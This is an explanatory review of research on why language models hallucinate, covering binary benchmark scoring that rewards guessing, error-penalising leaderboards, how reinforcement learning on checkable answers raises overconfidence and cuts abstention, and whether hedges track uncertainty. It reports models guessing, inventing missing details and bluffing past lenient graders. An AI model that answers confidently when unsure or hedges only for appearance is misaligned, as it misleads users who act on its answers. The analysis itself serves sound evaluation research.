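Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for a model that answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. (The preprint's definition reverses the inequality.) The model does not have to state a probability. An auditor can test for this behaviour by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

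The 2026 version of their argument, in *Nature*, adds an experiment with four frontier models and 4,326 questions. The researchers either hid or stated the scoring rule, and tested a consistency check as a way to reduce errors. Some scores were negative at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than the zero a program would get by always replying "I don't know". The score for $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones is $R - W\,t/(1-t)$, where $t/(1-t)$ is the penalty, so it is negative whenever $R/(R+W)$ is below $t$. A negative score therefore means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

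### What popular benchmarks give for "I don't know"

To see how common binary scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine use it and give no credit for abstaining.

| How the benchmark marks an answer | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), MuSR (reasoning about stories) | None |
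| Multiple choice or a match with a reference answer | BBH (varied reasoning tasks), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | None |
| A match with a reference answer | Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), the hardest part of MATH (competition mathematics) | None |
| A program runs checks | IFEval (following instructions), SWE-bench (repairing software) | None |
| A language model gives a grade from 1 to 10 | WildBench (requests from real users) | Partial |

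Even WildBench may discourage abstention. Its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a "fair" response containing a hallucination. Language models also help grade Omni-MATH, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, and they sometimes accept wrong answers, so a bluff can earn a point.

How much a model gains by guessing depends on the benchmark's format. Blind guessing gets about 10% of MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions right. A random change to a program will almost never pass SWE-bench's tests, so a model gains very little by submitting one, although it loses nothing. The theorem shows that guessing is never worse than abstaining on a binary benchmark, but it doesn't show that the difference is large enough to matter when developers compare models.

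Kalai and colleagues argue that one more hallucination test would not solve the problem, because binary scoring is so widespread. They say developers could use a single test to correct chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly", since dropping the word has little effect on other scores. But a model that learns to abstain loses marks on every binary benchmark where some of its guesses would have been right. They also cite the 2025 *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, which found that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction".

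Some newer tests count false statements against a model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page reports that the organisation's version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey now gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. This removes the reward for inventing a case citation, but a model that hands back the task because it cannot find the law still gets no credit.

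### Do scoreboards make models guess?

The theorem describes the best strategy for getting a high score. Running a benchmark does not change a model's weights, so scores can affect behaviour only by influencing which data, methods and finished models developers choose. When developers choose the options that score higher, they may also select for a tendency to guess. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward changes the weights directly, so it is a separate cause.

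Researchers disagree about how directly benchmarks contribute to hallucinations. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that current training and evaluation reward confident guessing, "which directly promotes hallucinations". In OpenAI's summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues write more cautiously that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives, because accuracy-only leaderboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

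Their main example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

Ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first by 2 percentage points, although it made almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the order.

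The comparison is weaker evidence that scoreboards caused o4-mini to guess. o4-mini attempted an additional 51% of the questions. If the two models knew the same facts, it got only about 4% of those right, so guessing raised its score by about 2 points. A gain of that size could decide a close contest between two versions of a model, but on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score near 24% by more than a point in either direction. Small gains would matter more if developers averaged them over dozens of benchmarks.

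Binary benchmarks did not prevent OpenAI from building and releasing the more cautious model, which abstained on half of the questions and scored lower on this accuracy measure. In the Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, OpenAI says that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

Differences between companies also show that scoring rules alone can't explain how much models guess, since all the companies could see the same public leaderboards. When it launched AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises errors, in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. By its measure, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 28%, while the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times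 as high.

Other stages of training could also produce guessing. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters can mark down refusals more than factual errors, and fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to invent others. Penalising errors in every benchmark would not remove either effect.

The *Nature* experiment does not separate these causes either. Telling a finished model the scoring rule can show how it responds to that instruction, but not how it learned to guess. To isolate the effect of scoreboards, researchers would need to start two development runs from the same base model, select data and intermediate versions by accuracy in one and by a penalised score in the other, and compare how often the finished models abstain. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports only the claim that binary benchmarks reward guessing and hide the errors it causes, and that developers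 who value caution can still train for it.

### Three rates with the same name

Tests that count errors and abstentions separately avoid some of this problem, but they do not all mean the same thing by "hallucination rate". OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison equates it with the error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis uses

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

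The denominator is every question the model did not get fully right. A third option is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which is what matters to someone who has just received an answer. The three definitions give very different results on the SimpleQA figures.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
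| Questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

More than half of the answers GPT-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong, although it looks fairly reliable in the first row. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score −4, slightly worse than a program that always abstained.

Artificial Analysis' rate is meant to measure how a model responds when it lacks the answer. It leaves out the questions the model got right, so it can be misleading on its own. A model that answered 95% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a rate of 100%, while one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues observe that it can be easier for a small model to identify its limits. A model that can't answer any questions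 in Māori can decline them all, whereas a model that can answer some has to estimate its confidence each time.

### Error and abstention rates in current models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources, and the models being tested answer from memory, without searching the web. The main score runs from −100 to 100 and penalises wrong guesses more than abstentions. A model gets 0 if it always abstains or if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

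The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models initially beat that standard by scoring above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13. The top score then rose quickly, to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in Artificial Analysis's spring 2026 listing and to 44 for GPT-6 Astra by September.

The choice of score changed the ranking in the spring results. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third on the main score, with 20. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition implies, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined, or only partly answered, about 6%. OpenAI's researchers had published their argument against rewarding guesses several months earlier. GPT-6 Astra did better, scoring 44. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so on the same reading it got at most about 21% wrong.

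General ability and caution do not always go together. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that in March 2026 xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 48 on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, compared with 57 for the two leaders. Yet its 22% hallucination rate was the lowest of any model tested up to then.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' scores, so the scores from the two versions do not form a single trend. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers had trained their models on the published questions.

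Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Subtracting its score from its accuracy gives an estimate of its errors, $68 - 46 = 22$% of all questions. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, so its accuracy $a$ satisfies $a - 0.11(100 - a) = 54$, which gives about 59%.

| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
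|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score, penalty 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Net score, penalty 3 | about 45 | about 2 |
| Net score, penalty 9 | about 18 | about −130 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, though this may be because it guesses more. It scores higher if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. It could suit someone who checks every answer and wants as many leads as possible. Carbon is much better for someone who will act on the answer without checking it. This comparison assumes that the models would behave the same way whatever the penalty, but Fable might decline to answer more often if the instructions stated a penalty of 9.

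Even the leading models can be hard to compare in a single phrase. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, makes fewer errors, with a hallucination rate of 4%. Carbon has the best net score and gives more right answers than Argon. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can be no higher than about 48%.

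Many people use these models with web search, which can supply facts that a model has not memorised. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test that the company Oumi ran for the *New York Times* on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Google's AI-written search summaries were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, which made them harder to check.

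Google called the study flawed, saying that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The benchmark's developers also kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, which makes error rates higher than on ordinary questions. Oumi used its own AI model to mark the answers, which adds an unknown amount of error. An accuracy of 91% also does not show how much of the other 9% was false statements rather than failures to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not change the incentive, because a binary grader still rewards a guess when search finds nothing useful.

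### Changing the score or adding a column

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks compute their scores, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would keep the scores and report a calibration figure beside each one. They argue that "training optimizes what we measure", so calibration will keep getting worse while developers don't measure it. They want leaderboards to include a calibration column and reviewers to treat its absence from a paper as a flaw, like omitting basic training settings.

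The extra column needs only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and most benchmarks already produce the mark. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's position paper contains no new experiments, so it does not show that publishing a calibration figure would change what developers do.

The two proposals reward different abilities. Suppose two models each get 90% of their answers right, but only one has low confidence in the wrong 10%. A calibration column would distinguish them even if both answered every question, whereas a penalised score would do so only if the better-calibrated model abstained when its confidence was low. However, a developer can ignore a calibration column and keep competing on accuracy, while a penalty changes which model ranks first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the proposals compatible.

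The penalty for a wrong answer has to reflect how much the error matters, which varies by use. With a penalty of 1, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If it is 55% sure of each of 100 drug doses, it scores best on average by giving all of them, even though it should expect 45 to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the task and the user, but argue that an arbitrary or even random threshold is still fair if the instructions state it.

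Some evidence suggests that general leaderboards can reward caution. Version 4.2 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index included AA-Omniscience as one of its ten tests. Later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. The model tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53. A developer trying to raise its score on the index therefore has a reason to reduce wrong guesses, although the other tests may still reward guessing.

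Both proposals work best on short answers. Kalai and colleagues' framework counts a biography with forty true claims and one false one as an error, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural for long answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also describe confidence and correctness in long answers as an open research problem.

Marking each response as right, wrong or declined also doesn't account for hedges. A wrong date gets the same score whether or not the answer includes a warning that the date may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other ways to signal uncertainty, but their scoring rule covers only the decision to answer or abstain.

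## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers raises confidence

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) uses a benchmark's scoring rule to update the model's weights directly. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing earns more on average than "I don't know", as it does on benchmarks.

### Eight attempts at one question

Many experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training question, the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each attempt:

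$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose one of eight attempts is right, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". With the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt has an advantage of $0.875/0.33 = 2.65$. The five wrong attempts and the two that say "I don't know" all have an advantage of $-0.125/0.33 = -0.38$.

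| Attempts | Advantage, errors earn 0 | Advantage, errors earn −1 |
|---|---|---|
| One right | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Five wrong | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| Two abstentions | −0.38 | +0.71 |

The usual reward scores abstaining the same as answering wrongly, so training discourages both equally. If wrong answers lose a point, training encourages abstaining, though less than it encourages answering correctly.

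When all eight attempts at a question fail, the usual reward is 0 for each, so the question has no effect on training. Training therefore does not encourage a model to abstain, even on questions it can never answer. If errors were penalised, each abstention in a group of six errors and two abstentions would have an advantage of +1.73.

Once some attempts succeed, training keeps pushing the model towards certainty until all of them do. If seven of the eight are right, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, whether it is an error or an "I don't know". When all eight are right, their rewards are equal, so the question again has no effect.

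### What the reward alone can show

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that overconfidence follows from this kind of reward. For a question $x$, let $\mathcal{Y}^+$ be the set of complete responses that end in the right answer. The expected reward is the total probability that the model $\pi$ gives to the set:

$$J = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} \pi(y \mid x)$$

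Their proposition is that, unless training also rewards variety, any model that maximises $J$ puts all its probability on a single right response. $J$ is linear in the probabilities, which cannot be negative and must add to 1. A linear function on such a set reaches its maximum at a corner, where one response has probability 1.

The proof does not fully establish the proposition, because putting all the probability on one response need not be the only way to maximise reward. If a short solution and a long one are both right, a model that writes each half the time earns the same full reward as one that always writes the short one. Ma and colleagues concede in an appendix that any spread of probability over right responses is equally good. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the weaker claim that training for expected reward can, in practice, put much of the probability on single outputs.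 Chance could contribute, because if only the short solution appears among the eight attempts, training reinforces only that solution.

The flaw has little effect on confidence in the final answer. All correct responses give the same answer, so a model that maximises the reward gives that answer with probability 1. This is not overconfidence on the training question itself, since the answer is correct.

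Overconfidence appears only when the model carries this certainty over to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that it will, because a model's probabilities change smoothly with the question while the right answer can change abruptly. If someone alters one condition in a familiar problem, the old method may fail while the model remains almost certain of it. This plausibly explains how overconfidence could spread, but it doesn't show how often it does. The proposition also assumes that nothing holds the model near its starting point. Ma and colleagues remove the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* describes this as common practice.

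The proposition concerns token confidence and does not directly cover wording. "It may be 12" and "it is certainly 12" get the same reward if 12 is right. But GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it, including hedges. If firm phrases are more common in right attempts than in wrong ones, training could make them more common in all attempts, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

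### Confidence before and after training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition mathematics, with the model's thinking mode switched off. The model's average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its positive calibration error (PCE), a version of ECE that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In their text, Ma and colleagues give these PCE figures for AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, but in their results table they list them as averages over five mathematics tests. In the table, PCE on AIME 2024 rises from 0.431 to 0.505.

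| Qwen3-8B, average of five mathematics tests | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token confidence, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both token confidence and stated confidence. Ma and colleagues use PCE because ECE can fall just because accuracy improves. PCE supports their claim that overconfidence grew for token confidence, but not for stated confidence. Both also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and after training the model's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at it.

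Some of these figures cannot describe the same measurement. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. After GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 42.5%, so an average confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.555, but the reported value is 0.370. The paper's formula also implies that PCE cannot exceed ECE, but it does in several rows. Token confidence clearly rose, but how much it rose relative to accuracy is unclear. Taken at face value, confidence rose by about 10 points while accuracy rose by 15 on AIME 2024 and by 11 on average, so $\Delta$, the rise in confidence minus the rise in accuracy, is slightly negative.

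The results for other models are similar. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, ECE fell in nine of ten combinations of model and mathematics test. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks, PCE rose on all three tests, though on one it rose only from 0.397 to 0.411. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the "calibration degeneration" that Ma and colleagues describe. GRPO raised token confidence and made it a poorer guide to which answers were wrong, while higher accuracy reduced the average error in confidence.

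Training can hardly raise the confidence of a model that is already almost certain of everything. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, reinforcement learning with GRPO lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in all 12 combinations of model and test. The smallest model's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 67.5% to 73.7%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose only from about 97% to 98%.

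The same study offers an explanation for this ceiling. When a model reasons before answering, its last token only repeats a decision it has already made. Once it has written that option B fits best, it will almost certainly write "B" next, however much doubt it expressed earlier. The researchers sampled 64 attempts per question from the models before GRPO and concluded that reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated attempts to favour. The probability of the final token is therefore a poor measure of a reasoning model's confidence, with or without RLVR.

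*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* used the concentration of a Qwen model's next-token probabilities as a measure of confidence, before and during its reasoning on four mathematics tests. Before reasoning began, the original model's confidence predicted which problems it would solve slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.594 (chance is 0.5). After training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the AUROC was 0.320, which means the model tended to be more confident before problems it would fail than before those it would solve.

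Training had the opposite effect on finished solutions, where the model had already chosen an approach and its confidence became informative. Taking the most common answer among many attempts gave the GRPO-trained model an average accuracy of 57.4%. Counting only the most confident 10% of attempts raised that to 62.8%, while the same filter raised the original model's accuracy only from 46.2% to 46.4%. Part of the trained model's average gain is uncertain, because the largest improvement, from 29.3% to 40.7%, came from a 30-problem test and amounts to three or four problems.

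### A bias in GRPO itself

Dividing by the standard deviation can cause overconfidence even when the reward favours accurate probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict events that depend partly on chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so the best strategy is to state the true probability.

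Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model predicts 70%, 80% and 90% in three attempts. All three predictions are scored against the same outcome, so the expected advantage of each is an average over the two possible outcomes.

| Prediction | Expected advantage without the division | Expected advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 80% | +0.023 | +0.08 |
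| 90% | −0.021 | +0.70 |

Training favours the true probability if the rewards are not divided by their standard deviation, but favours the prediction of 90% if they are. The three rewards have a standard deviation of 0.10 if the event happens and 0.45 if it does not, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward. This bias makes predictions more extreme, which in turn increases the bias.

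In a simulation with 20 categories of event, GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest value available, 1% or 99%. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. On new genes, ECE was 0.29 with GRPO, 0.04 with GRPO without the division, and 0.04 with PPO. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in all three cases.

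This bias is separate from the one Ma and colleagues describe. With rewards of 1 and 0 on a question with a fixed answer, the division scales all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it can't turn a discouraged answer into an encouraged one. Removing the division would correct a forecaster trained on chance events, but a right-or-wrong reward would still favour certainty and penalise abstention.

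### Unanswerable questions

The worked example suggests that RLVR will make models abstain less. Unanswerable questions are a good test of this because extra knowledge would not justify an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on false premises, some have no known answer, and others lack essential details. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The researchers also removed the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question.

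A response counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out missing information. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, where they often invented the missing details.

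The 24% figure does not isolate the effect of RLVR, because both models learned to reason by imitating solutions written by other models. Kirichenko and colleagues provide better evidence by testing Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization mostly increased appropriate abstention, except on questions that lacked context. Abstention then fell after RLVR, which used mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Huang and colleagues also found that Tülu 3's confident errors rose at this stage.

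In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, telling each model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. When tested on unanswerable mathematics and factual questions, every model refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Because PPO does not divide by a group's standard deviation, GRPO's bias cannot explain the drop in refusals.

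In a second version, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make these problems by altering solvable ones. One solvable problem was to find the number erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest, and the altered version left out where the list starts. After ordinary training, the model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained on the mixture replied that it did not know.

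| Refusal rate after training | Word problems, ordinary | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The contrast supports the view that the loss comes from what developers reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 points, though it fell by 10 on one small test. The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems, and its average refusal rate reached about 90% when they made up 30% of the training data.

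Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but their tests do not show this for factual knowledge. The only answerable questions were mathematical. All the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would also score 100%. The test also counted only the exact reply "I don't know", so a model that explained what was missing in its own words got no credit.

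Prompting can recover some abstention without further training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the user's question, made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with little rise in needless refusals. They doubt that this repairs the models' reasoning about uncertainty, but the result suggests that part of the decline in abstention reflects a habit of answering rather than a lost ability. Reasoning models also expressed more uncertainty in their working than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that these models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction.

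In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 made more false claims than the earlier o1, an early sign of the problem in commercial models. This comparison could not isolate the effect of RLVR, since both were reasoning models and differed in other ways. The increase has not continued across newer models. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, which was released alongside o3. Hallucination rates among leading models in autumn 2026 varied widely. Reasoning models can therefore be cautious, but their developers don't disclose enough about the rewards to show why some are more cautious than others.

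### Why reasoning models can state their confidence better

Some evidence appears to contradict these findings. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. They asked each model to solve the problem, think about how sure it was and then choose one of ten confidence grades, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

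| Stated confidence on trivia questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, its reasoning counterpart | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4-32B | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1-32B, its reasoning counterpart | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 |

Accuracy barely differs within each pair, so it cannot explain the lower expected calibration error. The ordinary Qwen model gave more than 80% of its answers one of the two highest confidence grades, while its reasoning counterpart used a wider range.

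Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's reasoning. When a model considers another answer, checks it and backtracks, it gains evidence about how doubtful its first answer was. Stated confidence became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and less accurate when the researchers removed these steps. Non-reasoning models also improved when the researchers showed them examples of such reasoning, without changing their weights.

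Differences in thinking time explain much of the conflict between these results and those of Ma and colleagues, who kept thinking mode off and compared one model before and after GRPO. Their experiment measures the effect of the reward, while Yoon and colleagues' comparison also includes the benefit of thinking longer. RLVR may make a model's confidence less informative but also teach the model to check its work, which gives it a better basis for stating its confidence. This second effect depends on someone asking the model how confident it is. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence rating every time, and had to force some of the reasoning models to think about their confidence at all.

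Letting a model think for longer doesn't always make it better at judging uncertainty. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested models on climate science statements that experts had labelled by degree of certainty. Reasoning models had the best scores, but giving them a larger thinking budget made them more overconfident. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, letting s1.1 think for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones stayed the same or fell. Checking can reveal a mistake in a trivia answer or a calculation, but it may help less when the evidence is incomplete, because a model can use the extra time to produce arguments for an answer that the evidence doesn't support.

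## When hedging and meta-commentary inform the reader and when they only look helpful

Reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than other models when asked, but people rarely ask in everyday use, so readers mostly have to rely on the hedges and remarks that a model adds unprompted. A hedge such as "probably" or "I may be wrong" is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Otherwise, it makes the answer sound modest without helping readers decide whether to trust it.

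### Two models that sound equally modest

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, get 700 right and hedge 400 of their answers. One hedges at random, so its answers are right 70% of the time with or without a hedge. The other hedges selectively, so its hedged answers are right 40% of the time and its plain answers 90%.

| | Random hedges | Selective hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers, right and wrong | 280 and 120 | 160 and 240 |
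| Plain answers, right and wrong | 420 and 180 | 540 and 60 |
| Share of wrong answers with a hedge | 40% | 80% |
| Share of right answers with a hedge | 40% | 23% |
| AUROC of the hedge | 0.5 | 0.79 |

The difference matters when a reader acts on the hedges. Checking 400 hedged answers at three minutes each takes 20 hours with either model. With random hedges, the reader finds 120 errors, or one every ten minutes, the same as when checking 400 answers chosen at random. With selective hedges, the reader finds 240 errors, or one every five minutes, and 60 errors remain among the plain answers instead of 180.

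A disclaimer on every answer also fails the test, though it can still correct a reader's general impression. A reader who assumed the model was right 95% of the time may lower their estimate to nearer 70%. But a single notice at the top of the page would do this just as well.

A model can also pass the test for a poor reason. Suppose it hedges every medical answer and no geography answers, and is right on 50% of the medical questions and 90% of the geography questions. Overall, its hedged answers are wrong more often than its plain ones. But a patient who gets ten medical answers sees the same caveat on all ten and can't tell which five to doubt. Within a subject, too, the model needs to hedge wrong answers more often than right ones.

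### Whether hedges follow the model's own uncertainty

Most research on hedging compares the wording of an answer with the model's own uncertainty, not with whether the answer is correct. If a well-calibrated model hedges the answers that it would change on a second attempt, it will also tend to hedge the answers that are wrong.

In their 2024 study, Yona and colleagues call this match faithfulness. For an answer that makes one claim, they define it as

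$$F = 1 - |\mathrm{dec} - \mathrm{conf}|$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is how certain the wording sounds and $\mathrm{conf}$ is how consistently the model repeats the claim. A claim that sounds 90% certain, but which half of the model's other attempts contradict, scores 0.6. To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues average the scores so that every confidence level from 0 to 1 counts equally. They call the result cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. A model that states everything flatly has a $\mathrm{dec}$ of 1, so its $F$ equals its confidence and its cMFG is 0.5.

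Researchers tested five GPT and Gemini models on questions about obscure people and things, and on questions people had typed into a search engine. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and their scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the researchers asked for hedges on uncertain answers, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on the obscure questions, but every other score was below 0.6. The link between wording and confidence was weak. Models hedged some claims that they repeated consistently, and stated some claims without a hedge even though those claims changed from one answer to the next.

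*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with whichever of five prompts worked best on each dataset.

That rise does not show that the models put their hedges in the right places. If a model words every claim with the same certainty $d$, its cMFG is

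$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

The formula gives 0.5 at $d = 1$, 0.60 at $d = 0.89$ and 0.75 at $d = 0.5$. A model could therefore match the typical best score in the study, 0.60, by making every claim sound slightly less certain, whatever its confidence. A model that said every answer had a 50% chance of being right would beat every score in the main results of both studies, although its hedges would give the reader no information. ECE has the same weakness.

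Hedging every answer equally cannot raise the correlation between a model's wording and its confidence. Liu and colleagues report this correlation using each model's averages across the datasets. It was statistically significant in only two of the 16 models, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3 8B is built on that Llama model, so the two results come from one model at different stages of training.

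| Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B | cMFG, no instruction to hedge | cMFG, best prompts | Correlation of wording and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| After direct preference optimization | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| After RLVR | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.52 to 0.55 under the best prompts, and suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow requests to express uncertainty. The correlations are less favourable. The base model's wording was less certain on datasets where its answers varied more, but most of that correlation had disappeared by the end of preference training. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model also had a correlation near zero, at −0.09.

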